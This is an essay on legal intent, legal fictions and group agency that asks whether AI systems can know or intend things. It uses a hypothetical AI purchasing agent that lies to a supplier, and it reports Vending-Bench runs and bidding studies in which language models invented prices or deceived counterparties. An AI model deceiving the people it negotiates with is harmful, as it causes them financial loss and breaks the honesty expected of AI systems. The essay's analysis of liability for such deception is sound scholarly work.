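# Group agency, AI systems and the legal fiction of machine intent

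## Intent, liability and legal fictions

Machine intent is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts with purposes and knowledge of its own, or that people may reason as if it did. It is related to two older ideas. Philosophers who study group agency ask whether an organisation, such as a company or a parliament, can have beliefs and intentions distinct from those of its members. Courts have treated companies as if they had states of mind for more than a century, because most crimes require one. AI systems now advise, negotiate and buy on behalf of businesses, often without anyone reading each message before it is sent, and lawyers disagree about how much of the older thinking applies to them. The disagreement matters because many legal rules make someone liable only if somebody knew or intended something.

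### What intent does in law

In contract law, whether a deal is binding depends on intent. The standard American example is Lucy v. Zehmer, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. Zehmer signed a paper agreeing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that the outcome depended on what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer, not on his private thoughts. This test is an objective standard, meaning that it measures conduct against what a reasonable person would do or understand.

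Criminal law uses intent to grade blame. A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners. Lawyers call this state of mind mens rea. In the United States, the best-known scale of mens rea comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The scale has four levels, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. It was partly meant to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*.

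A man burning leaves beside his neighbour's barn could be at any of the four levels if the barn burns down. He acts purposely if destroying it is his "conscious object", a phrase from New Jersey's enactment of the scale (Justia, *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2022). He acts knowingly if he only wants to be rid of the leaves but is practically certain that the barn will catch fire. He is reckless if he sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will catch fire and carries on anyway. He is at most negligent if he never thinks of the risk but a reasonable person would have noticed it.

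Purpose, knowledge and recklessness describe a person's actual state of mind, whereas negligence is an objective standard, so a person can be negligent while thinking of nothing in particular. Strict liability requires no fault at all, only that the person did the thing or caused the harm. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence for murder, a felony or a misdemeanour, but a person may be guilty of a minor offence, called a "violation", without any of them.

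In tort, the law of civil wrongs such as assault, negligence and fraud, a defendant who acted intentionally faces broader liability with fewer defences, and may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. A defendant can act intentionally without wishing to do harm. In Garratt v. Dailey (1955), a case from Washington State, a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she fell. The court held that he had the intent needed for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

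### Inferring intent and imputing it

Courts cannot observe a defendant's intent directly, so they infer it from conduct. In Morissette v. United States (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from a government practice range and sold them for scrap. He said he thought the government had abandoned them. The trial judge ruled that this belief was no defence, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that the jury had to decide whether he had meant to steal. The jury would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, as juries usually do. Just Security describes another case, People v. Knoller, in which a woman's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. The California Supreme Court held that implied malice, which is enough for second-degree murder, required that she herself was aware she was endangering life. The evidence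 of her awareness was a series of warnings and about thirty earlier incidents in which the dogs had bitten, lunged or got out of control.

Courts sometimes impute a state of mind, meaning that they treat a person as having it without finding that the person did. If someone aims at one victim and hits another, courts treat them as having intended to hit the second. Someone who deliberately avoids learning an awkward fact may count as knowing it, which lawyers call willful blindness. Courts also treat employees' knowledge or intent as the company's own.

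Gervais and Nay conclude that intent in law is a normative tool for allocating responsibility and has never simply described anyone's inner life. The contract cases support this, but the criminal cases do so only in part, because inferring intent is different from imputing it. A jury that infers intent from conduct is still making a finding about the defendant's own mind, and the defendant can defeat it by showing an honest mistake, as Morissette tried to do. Courts also sometimes require proof of an actual mental state. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites Counterman v. Colorado, in which the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the speaker subjectively understood the threatening character of the statements. Ayres and Balkin explain this requirement as a protection for liberty, since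 people would hold back from lawful speech if an unreasonable choice of words were enough to convict them. The functional account is therefore right that courts can do without a real state of mind for some purposes, but this does not mean they can do so for all.

### Legal fictions

A legal fiction is a statement that a court treats as true for a limited purpose, knowing that it is or may be false. A court uses one when it imputes a state of mind that it knows or suspects to be absent. The old English Court of Exchequer, for example, existed to deal with the king's revenue, but private creditors wanted to sue there. A creditor would therefore allege that he owed the king money and could not pay because the defendant had not paid him. This was often invented, but the court did not let the defendant dispute it. The court thus took on ordinary private debts without changing its official rule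 about the king's revenue.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the most influential account of legal fictions in three essays published in 1930. He defined a fiction as either a statement made with full or partial awareness that it is false, or "a false statement recognized as having utility". Awareness of the falsehood distinguishes a fiction from a mistake, and because everyone in the courtroom can share that awareness, a fiction, unlike a lie, need not deceive anyone. *Constitutional Fictions*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that Fuller compared fictions to the working assumptions of physics, as scaffolding that lawyers should be able to remove once it has served its purpose. Petroski (2013), in *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language*, stresses that Fuller's essays present legal fictions as one example of something that happens in many specialised languages.

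The words "may be false" in the definition are important when it is applied to machines. If AI systems have no intentions, a court that treats one as intending to deceive is using a fiction in Fuller's strict sense, but if some do have intentions, the same wording in the judgment could be an ordinary finding of fact.

Talk about a machine's intent is also easy to misread. Someone who says that an AI system intended to mislead a customer may mean that it really had that intention, or only that a court should treat it as having had one when deciding who pays. Listeners sometimes take the statement to mean that the system is a legal person, which the law allows to hold rights, duties and liabilities in its own name.

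Having wants or intentions, being a legal person and being treated as one are separate things. A dog has wants but cannot own property or commit a crime. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without supposing that the river wants anything. A company is a legal person, and courts treat it as having intentions, but philosophers dispute whether it really has any. The Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman, whose view *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* (2010) discusses, gave the case of a judge who lets an unincorporated group sue although only legal persons have that right. The judge is using a legal fiction, which does not make the group a legal person.

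Gervais and Nay also separate the legal status of AI systems from attribution, a legal rule that counts the act or state of mind of one thing as that of another. They argue that courts can give legal effect to the behaviour of AI systems without making them legal persons. This seems right, but it leaves open which states of mind a court should attribute, and to whom.

### The purchasing agent

Businesses act through others. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or organisation, called the principal. Philosophers use "agent" more broadly, for anything that acts on its own beliefs and goals, while software companies use it for an AI program that carries out a task over many steps. A program can be an agent in this last sense without being one in law or philosophy.

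Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The usual case is an employer who is liable for what an employee did in the course of the job. The employer can be liable without having been careless or even having known what the employee did. But normally the employee must have committed a wrong, because the employer's liability is based on it.

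Suppose a wholesaler sets up an AI purchasing agent and tells it to cut costs. The agent writes to a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, which is false. The supplier believes the message, lowers its price to keep the order, and sells at a loss. Nobody at the wholesaler or the company that developed the system knew about the false statement or wanted it made.

Most of this is plausible. AI agents are already negotiating supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report. Something close to the false quote occurred in a simulation that Andon Labs describes in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The firm gave each model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it could. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier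 had refused its request for a lower price. The model then wrote to a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented figure.

All three models that Andon Labs tested made false claims of this sort to suppliers, although an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, never had. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model as it wrote, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is a sensible rule for separating lies from mistakes, but it is much less clear whether it identifies knowledge in the sense that a court would require.

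AI agents can deceive without being told to. In the bidding experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), they did so at a rate above 0.84 by default. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they fabricated more but did not win more bids. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) illustrates the incentive to deceive with language models that bargain as buyer and seller. Both gain from a deal at any price between $1 and $2, but each may have private information, so a false statement can shift the price in favour of the model that makes it.

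The supplier's natural complaint is fraud. According to LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, a textbook chapter, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably did so. In the purchasing case, the supplier relied on a false statement about something that plainly mattered to the price, and lost money. A court might well find that reliance reasonable. The two mental elements are the problem. No human being knew the statement was false, was reckless about its truth, or intended the supplier to rely on it, because no human being had the statement in mind.

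Some courts have not required proof that the speaker knew the statement was false. In Maser v. Lind (1967), the Nebraska Supreme Court said that a misrepresentation was actionable even if the speaker made it innocently, according to a later judgment in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*. But the usual rule requires knowledge or recklessness, and a supplier who cannot show either has to rely on weaker claims. It might argue that the wholesaler set up or supervised the system carelessly. It might also try to cancel the sale for innocent misrepresentation, but that is of little use once the wholesaler has resold the goods.

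If a human purchasing clerk had instead sent the same message, knowing it was false, the clerk would have committed fraud, and the wholesaler would very likely have been liable as the employer, even if its managers were honest. With software in the clerk's place, the supplier's loss and the wholesaler's gain are the same, but no person knew the message was false. Ayres and Balkin warn that where liability depends on intention, this might immunise the use of AI programs. Just Security describes a similar gap in criminal law, where an AI system may do real damage and leave "no obvious person to punish".

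A court could close the gap by treating the purchasing agent as having known that its statement was false, and then holding the wholesaler responsible for what its agent knew. But once the court attributes knowledge and intent to the system, the wholesaler can argue, as it could not before, that the deception was the system's own doing and that nobody at the company took part in it. If the court declines to attribute knowledge to the system, the wholesaler can argue that there was no fraud because nobody knew the statement was false.

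## When an organisation counts as an agent

The supplier's fraud claim is hard to establish because no human knew the quoted price was false. But the wholesaler is a company, and some philosophers think a company can know and intend things in its own right. If they are right, the wholesaler could have a state of mind that no director or clerk has, and a court that looked only at the staff would miss it.

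The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of this kind in a series of papers and their book *Group Agency* (2011). Their definition of agency does not mention human beings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent must have representational states (beliefs), which encode how things are. It must have motivational states (desires or goals), which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its environment to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

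The wholesaler could meet these conditions through ordinary purchasing. Suppose its sales forecast shows demand for soft drinks rising by a tenth next summer, its board has set a profit target, and its buyers place a larger order in the spring because of both. The forecast counts as a representational state because it affects the order. If it had shown falling demand, the order would have been smaller, whoever the buyers were. A forecast that the buyers ignored would not qualify. The wholesaler can meet the conditions without consciousness, feeling, or the ability to judge right from wrong that would make it fit for blame.

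A group agent is an organised collective that itself meets the conditions for agency, separately from its members. Most collections of people do not. Ascribing beliefs to the pedestrians on a street as a group, for example, would explain nothing about what they do. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello in distinguishing people who run to the same shelter in a storm, each for his own sake, from hunters who pursue an antelope together, each with a role and aware of the others' roles. Only the hunters have a shared goal. List would still not call them a group agent, and he says the same of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. The individuals' aims explain these joint actions. The trade union that called the strike, however, could be a group agent if it has an executive, a rule book and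 policies that outlast any one dispute.

Members of a group agent can disagree bitterly about its goals. According to List, such disagreement does not count against the group's agency as long as explaining its overall behaviour still requires treating it as an agent.

### French's decision structure

Peter French, an American philosopher, had already argued in 1979 that companies have intentions of their own. He located them in what he called the corporate internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who holds which post and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. These rules are usually embedded in the company's policies. One might require that a purchase above a certain sum have a board vote and fit the company's stated aims. When people in the right posts follow the rules, their separate acts add up to an act of the company, which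 has its own reason for it. For example, a company may change supplier to save money, even though one director voted for the change because he dislikes the old supplier and another because she wants to please the chairman.

French used this structure to separate companies, which he called conglomerates, from aggregates such as lynch mobs. Pfeiffer (1990), in *The central distinction in the theory of corporate moral personhood*, objected that the difference is at best one of degree, and that applying French's test to a real case takes a further, pragmatic judgment. That seems right, but it is less damaging to French's distinction than it sounds. A street gang with a leader and some customs falls somewhere between a mob and a bank, but that does not make the bank a mob. A more practical difficulty is that companies often do not make decisions the way their organisation charts prescribe. If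 everyone ignores a chart, then on List's conditions it would not be evidence of what the company believes or wants.

Pettit has since put more weight on what a group can say and stand by. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, which in a company mean roughly the following: purposive flexibility (it can pursue varying goals), individual acquiescence (its people go along with this), authorising a voice (somebody may speak for it), constructing a voice (what they say in its name is consistent), and a capacity for commitment (others can hold it to its word). *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* concludes that, in practice, only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent, since the group agents we recognise are all capable of contract and commitment.

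It is unclear how such a group could get started. Pettit holds that individuals become a corporate person by undertaking to reason at the collective level. But Townsend (2013) points out in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that it is hard to see how the collective could take this step without already being an agent. Perhaps the founders can take it by joint action, which needs only individuals with a shared goal. List allows that joint actions can be ingredients of group agency, so this solution seems open to him.

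### The argument that group agents are real

It is tempting to treat all this as a metaphor. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might just be short for something about its managers and shareholders. List answers with what he calls an indispensability argument, which has two premises:

1. For certain organised collectives, we cannot make sense of their behaviour without ascribing intentional agency to them.
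2. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

List supports the first premise by appealing to the social sciences. Economists model firms as rational actors, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook model of a self-interested actor better than any human does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. These examples show that treating organisations as agents is common and useful, but the claim that it is indispensable is much stronger. An economist who says that a firm maximises profit might be speaking loosely about managers whose bonuses depend on profit.

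The premise is most plausible where a pattern of behaviour survives a change of people. Suppose the wholesaler replaces its entire purchasing department over five years, but throughout that time switches supplier whenever a rival is five per cent cheaper. Someone who explained each switch by the beliefs and wishes of the buyer who made it would need a new explanation whenever a buyer left, and would have trouble saying why the behaviour stayed the same. In a firm whose owner makes every decision, by contrast, the owner's beliefs and goals explain everything the firm does, and the premise looks false. The argument therefore supports realism about some companies but not others, and legal personhood does not determine which.

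The second premise comes from a wider view in the philosophy of science that we should look to our best theories to learn what exists. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without them. This justification is only provisional, since the theories may change. But scientists also rely on assumptions they know to be false, such as frictionless surfaces, and Fuller likened legal fictions to such assumptions without taking the fictions to be true. List could reply that a physicist knows how to put the friction back in, so the frictionless surface was never indispensable. This reply rescues the second premise but makes the first harder to satisfy, because talking about firms as agents must now be indispensable to social scientists, not just convenient.

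Others accept that companies are agents but think it takes less to be one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, a strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything about which this strategy yields many useful predictions is by definition an intentional system. A volcano is not one, because treating it as wanting to erupt doesn't help us predict its behaviour. Deborah Tollefsen has defended group agency on this interpretivist basis. On this view, a company is an agent if the strategy works on it, and there is no further fact to discover. List's realism is stronger. He takes successful interpretation as good evidence that something meets the three conditions, but holds that meeting them is what makes it an agent.

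List's view and interpretivism can disagree about whether a company is an agent. Suppose the owner of a shell company secretly writes all its letters. An outsider might predict the company's moves very well by supposing that it wants to avoid tax. List can say that the outsider was misled, because the company has no working states of its own. An interpretivist can say that the owner is the better thing to interpret, but if both interpretations predict equally well, the interpretivist seems to have no grounds left for denying that the company is an agent. There is a similar difference in court between inferring a state of mind and imputing one. On List's view, a finding about what a company intended could fit its conduct and still be wrong, as a jury's finding about a thief's intent could be. Interpretivism leaves much less room for that kind of mistake.

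### Three directors and a vote

List and Pettit argue that a company's beliefs cannot always be just the majority view of its directors. If they were, talk of the company's own mind would add little. Suppose the wholesaler's three directors are deciding whether to adopt the AI purchasing agent. They all agree that the company should adopt it if, and only if, it will both cut costs and send suppliers accurate messages. They vote as follows.

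| | Will it cut costs? | Will its messages be accurate? | Should we adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. But if the board goes by the majority on every question, the company accepts both premises, accepts that they are enough to establish the conclusion, and rejects the conclusion. This is the discursive dilemma, which generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts with several judges. In one of their cases, an appellant should get a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each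 of the grounds.

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that there is none, given some assumptions about what the rule should be like. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "both are true". The assumptions are these:

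- The rule works for any combination of views that the members might hold, provided each member is consistent (universal domain).
- It gives the members equal weight, so that swapping two members' views changes nothing (anonymity).
- The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).
- The group ends up with a complete and consistent set of judgments. It accepts either a proposition or its denial, and nothing it accepts contradicts the rest.

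No rule satisfies all four. The votes in the table prove this for a board of three. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many directors accept it. Two directors think that the system will cut costs and one thinks that it won't. The group has to accept exactly one of these, so it must accept either the propositions with two supporters or the propositions with one. In the first case, it accepts both premises and the denial of the conclusion. In the second, it denies both premises and accepts the conclusion. Both results are contradictory. The same reasoning applies to a larger odd-sized board if the extra directors come in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything. On an even-sized board, a tie on a single proposition is enough, because the proposition and its denial have equal support and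 the group would have to accept both or neither.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the assumptions. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting is consistent if the members' views have a certain structure. Roughly, it must be possible to line the members up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The three directors cannot be lined up this way, and a company can hardly require its directors to hold views that fit the pattern.

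A group can sometimes form consistent judgments under weaker requirements. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) uses requirements modelled on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. These drop equal weight and ask only that there be no dictator, that the group respect unanimous views, and that it judge each proposition separately. Whether a group can meet them depends on how its propositions are connected. The wholesaler's board could meet them by accepting a proposition only if all three directors do and otherwise accepting its denial. The result is always consistent, but this is an odd way to form a belief, because any one director can commit the company to the view that the system's messages will be inaccurate.

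The more natural solution is to stop deciding every question by its own vote. In what List and Pettit call the premise-based procedure, the board votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results. The wholesaler then adopts the system although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. A company can even adopt a system that none of its directors thinks it should adopt. Suppose there is a third requirement, that the staff be able to supervise the system, and each director doubts a different one of the three. Every premise still passes by two votes to one, so the company adopts the system.

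The board could instead vote only on the conclusion, but it would then have no agreed reasons to apply to the next decision. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that avows purposes will eventually run into the dilemma, and has to resolve it by keeping its collective judgments consistent with one another, even when this means departing from what its members think.

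List and Pettit say that a group agent's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something in those contributions differs. But they deny that the group's attitude on a question reduces to the members' attitudes on that question. On the board in the table, and on another board where Director C agrees with Director B about everything, the directors oppose adopting the system by two to one. Under the premise-based procedure, the first company still adopts it, while the second doesn't, because only one of its directors expects the messages to be accurate. The directors' opinions about whether to adopt the system therefore don't determine the company's decision.

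Someone who knew the rule and all the votes on the premises could easily work out the group's conclusion. The theorem rules out reducing the group's judgments to its members' judgments question by question, but it allows a more complicated reduction. That is a real result, but it is weaker than the phrase "a mind of its own" suggests.

### What the individualists say

Kirk Ludwig accepts that "the company bought the stock" is often true but denies that this makes the company an agent. When two people carry a piano upstairs, both contribute to one event, and there is no third agent carrying it with them. Organisations are more complicated because they have roles. A spokesperson's announcement counts as the company's because the people concerned accept a rule that gives her that function, but every intention involved belongs to a human being. The directors intend to go along with whatever their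 procedure yields, and "the company has decided to adopt the system" describes what they are now committed to. A strength of this account is that it also explains how organisations survive staff turnover, since the roles remain when the people leave.

A realist can answer that this account explains who acted better than it explains what guided them. In the case with three premises, no director thinks that the company should adopt the system, and the technicians who install it may know nothing about the vote. To predict the company's next steps, one has to start from its decision and its goals. Knowing that everybody intends to follow the procedure isn't enough, because they would have the same intention if the procedure had produced the opposite result. Ludwig could reply that the decision is a public fact that people consult, like a timetable, and that a timetable has no beliefs.

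David Rönnegard and Manuel Velasquez argue that a company does not have intentions in the ordinary sense. An intention in that sense is a mental state that moves the body of the person who has it. A company has no such mind and no body, and everything it supposedly does is the work of employees who could have refused. A board resolution is a sentence that people choose to obey. Calling it the company's intention is either a figure of speech or a rule about how to treat the company, and neither describes a state the company is in.

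The realist should concede that a resolution on its own is not a belief. The three conditions concern the whole arrangement, in which people revise forecasts when sales figures come in, throw out resolutions that conflict with earlier ones, and place orders accordingly. To explain the role of individual employees, List and Pettit use the example of water boiling in a closed flask. A particular molecule triggers the crack in the flask, but if it hadn't, another would have, so the boiling explains why the flask was going to crack. Similarly, if one clerk refuses to place an order, a manager will usually find another who will. This answer works well for routine business, but less well for a rogue employee who does something that the organisation gave nobody else any reason to do. In that case, the individualist account looks better.

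I doubt that either side could settle the remaining disagreement by studying companies more closely.

The question is whether meeting the three conditions is enough to have an intention, or whether an intention also requires a conscious mind or a living body.

Another objection accepts the definition but questions how much the company's judgments explain. Director B opposes the purchasing agent and knows that the board uses the premise-based procedure. B can therefore vote against the first premise too, despite believing it. The premise then fails by two votes to one, and B gets the outcome B wanted. The company's official view is now that the system will not cut costs. Two of its three directors think this is false, and only B's tactics explain how the company came to hold it. A realist can say that the official view still predicts what the company does next, but explaining why the company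 holds that view may require looking at individuals.

Spiegel attacks List and Pettit's arguments one by one. On the impossibility theorem, she says that they assume a group agent and then credit it with autonomy, when they could simply say that the group had failed to form a joint view. She thinks that members in fact assent to the output, knowingly or not, and that theorists can relax the theorem's conditions until they find a workable rule. She is right that the theorem does not prove that any group agent exists, since it only shows which rules cannot produce consistent judgments. But the premise-based procedure also relaxes the conditions, so List and Pettit are doing the same thing she is. Members can also assent to a procedure and disagree with its result, as did the directors who all opposed the purchasing agent.

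Spiegel's objection to the argument from simplicity is better. Thermodynamics is simpler to use than statistical mechanics, but physicists can reduce the one to the other, and she expects that AI-assisted research may increasingly reduce explanations of groups to explanations of individuals in the same way. The convenience of treating groups as agents therefore doesn't prove that group agents exist. Spiegel accepts something very close to List's second premise, since she holds that we should assume the existence of whatever our best empirical theories describe. She disputes his first premise because she thinks the best theory of group behaviour is Tomasello's, which needs no agents except individuals. On that theory, early humans evolved the ability to pursue goals with a partner and, much later, the ability to follow the shared conventions of a large culture.

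The realist has two replies. First, a successful reduction might show what group agents consist of without showing that there are none, just as explaining a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules does not show that the gas has no temperature. Second, Tomasello's theory explains how human beings became able to form organisations, so it does not obviously compete with a group-level explanation of why a particular wholesaler changed its supplier.

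List and Pettit often compare a group and its members to a mind and its neurons, and Spiegel has found a weakness in the comparison. Nobody explains what a neuron does by its beliefs and desires, so a person's behaviour has no rival explanation of that sort. A company's behaviour always does, because its members have beliefs and desires. List and Pettit acknowledge the difference and say that it does not undermine the basic similarity. But it does seem to shift the burden of proof to the realist, who has to show, for a given company, that the explanation in terms of its members is worse.

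Finally, Spiegel criticises the argument that we need group agents to hold anyone responsible. She discusses the penalty of around five billion dollars that the US consumer-protection authority imposed on Facebook for privacy violations, and points out that the cost may fall on employees and investors who knew nothing about them. Even if such a penalty is useful, that would not show that Facebook is an agent. List agrees about the logic, and calls it a mistake to conclude that something can bear responsibility merely because saying so would avoid a gap in responsibility.

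Even if the realists are right about all of this, the supplier has not yet established fraud. The wholesaler may well be a group agent with the goal of cutting costs, and perhaps with a view about whether its software's messages would be accurate. But its beliefs are the ones that its forecasts, votes and reports produce, and none of these showed that the rival's lower price was invented. Only the purchasing software could have had anything like that knowledge. So the wholesaler knew of the falsehood only if the software had such a state and the software's states count as the company's own.

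## Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions

The wholesaler's purchasing agent runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then adjust to give useful answers. Whether this software knew the rival's price was invented depends on what it takes to know or intend something, and philosophers disagree about that at least as much for software as for companies.

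### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to talk about language models without first settling whether they have beliefs and desires. He describes them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p, where p is any claim, if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p" under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Quasi-desires are defined in the same way. An interpretivist such as Dennett would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means. He calls his position quasi-interpretivism.

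People have quasi-beliefs too, since their behaviour is interpretable in the right way, and their quasi-beliefs are also real beliefs. Attributing a quasi-belief to a system leaves open whether it is a real belief, whether anything inside the system corresponds to it, and whether the system is conscious. But the attribution can still be false. For example, if the purchasing agent quasi-believes that the rival charges ten dollars a case and quasi-desires the lowest price, it should not turn down an offer of nine. One can define quasi-intentions similarly, as intentions that a system's behaviour is interpretable as expressing.

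An obvious worry is that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have. Chalmers himself calls them "cheap" and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the apartment. A thermostat presumably has one about the temperature. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, adds ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its users' remarks into questions. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the user, but Congdon thinks a modern language model differs from ELIZA in kind. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly objects that interpretivism in general ascribes mental states to too many machines.

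The thermostat is a better example than ELIZA, because treating ELIZA as curious predicts its behaviour badly. A user who asked ELIZA what it had learned so far would get another question back. A thermostat does have quasi-beliefs, but only a few, all about one thing, whereas a language model has many that combine with one another. Nobody calls it fraud when a thermostat with a faulty sensor shows the wrong temperature, so a court that accepted quasi-knowledge as knowledge would need some reason beyond the definition to treat the purchasing agent's message differently.

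Congdon also objects that a model's quasi-beliefs change at once when a user tells it to act as a villain, so they look more like context-dependent predictions than a psychological state. Chalmers answers worries about instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that a system too erratic on a subject has no quasi-beliefs about it.

### Representations and dispositions to act

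Many philosophers require more than interpretable behaviour before they attribute beliefs and intentions to a system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They test for internal representations using five conditions taken from different theories: the internal states should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, figure in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a selection process comparable to evolution.

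Their main example is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did equally well on those games, so it cannot just have memorised what it had seen.

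Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because their training rewards them only for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a model do this. For example, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook. They conclude that the evidence for internal representations is strong, which makes it quite plausible that some state inside the purchasing agent represents the rival's real price.

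A representation is a belief only if it also guides what the system does, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on this inconclusive. AI agents that write software break a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails, which is hard to describe without mentioning goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents satisfy most leading accounts of belief and desire, partly because they represent things in ordinary English sentences that shape their behaviour. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that an agent's goals come from its user's instructions, that each session begins with no memory of the last, and that its tendencies may be a patchwork left by different stages of training.

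The point about instructions seems weak, because a human clerk who cuts costs on the boss's orders still intends to cut costs. The point about memory no longer holds for every system, since Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, describe assistants that keep their memory between sessions. The patchwork is a more serious problem. Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies: perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The first reply is enough for the supplier, because a fraud claim concerns one negotiation, regardless of what the same model would have said to somebody else.

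### Belief as a pattern on the surface

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a system's internal architecture matters only for the behaviour and experience it supports. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and feel as extraverts do, whatever one's brain is like. Similarly, to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason as someone who believes it would. Since he counts conscious experience among these dispositions, a machine with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer.

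For practical purposes he defines belief*, pronounced the same way, which drops the requirement of consciousness. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently says P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks directly.
- It often says P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P or says that it doesn't know.
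- It draws obvious conclusions from P when they matter to what it is about to write.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

This definition is harder to meet than Chalmers's, at least as Chalmers applies his to vacuum cleaners. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought the models of the day met it for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not generally. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it gave iron, and a few lines later cobalt. Those models are now several generations old, but his method of asking about one belief at a time still seems right.

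For the purchasing agent, this approach suggests looking at what the system did elsewhere. Suppose it told the supplier that the rival charged eight dollars but entered ten in the wholesaler's own records, and never tried to buy from the rival at eight. That pattern fits a belief* that the rival charges ten. Strictly, the system fails the first condition, since it said eight when the supplier asked. Any liar would fail it too, but Schwitzgebel's general account of belief allows for this because the dispositions only have to hold when nothing interferes. A jury would reason about a human clerk in much the same way. Schwitzgebel is also open to treating intentions as patterns of dispositions, in which case the same records would be evidence of intent.

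### Make-believe and role-play

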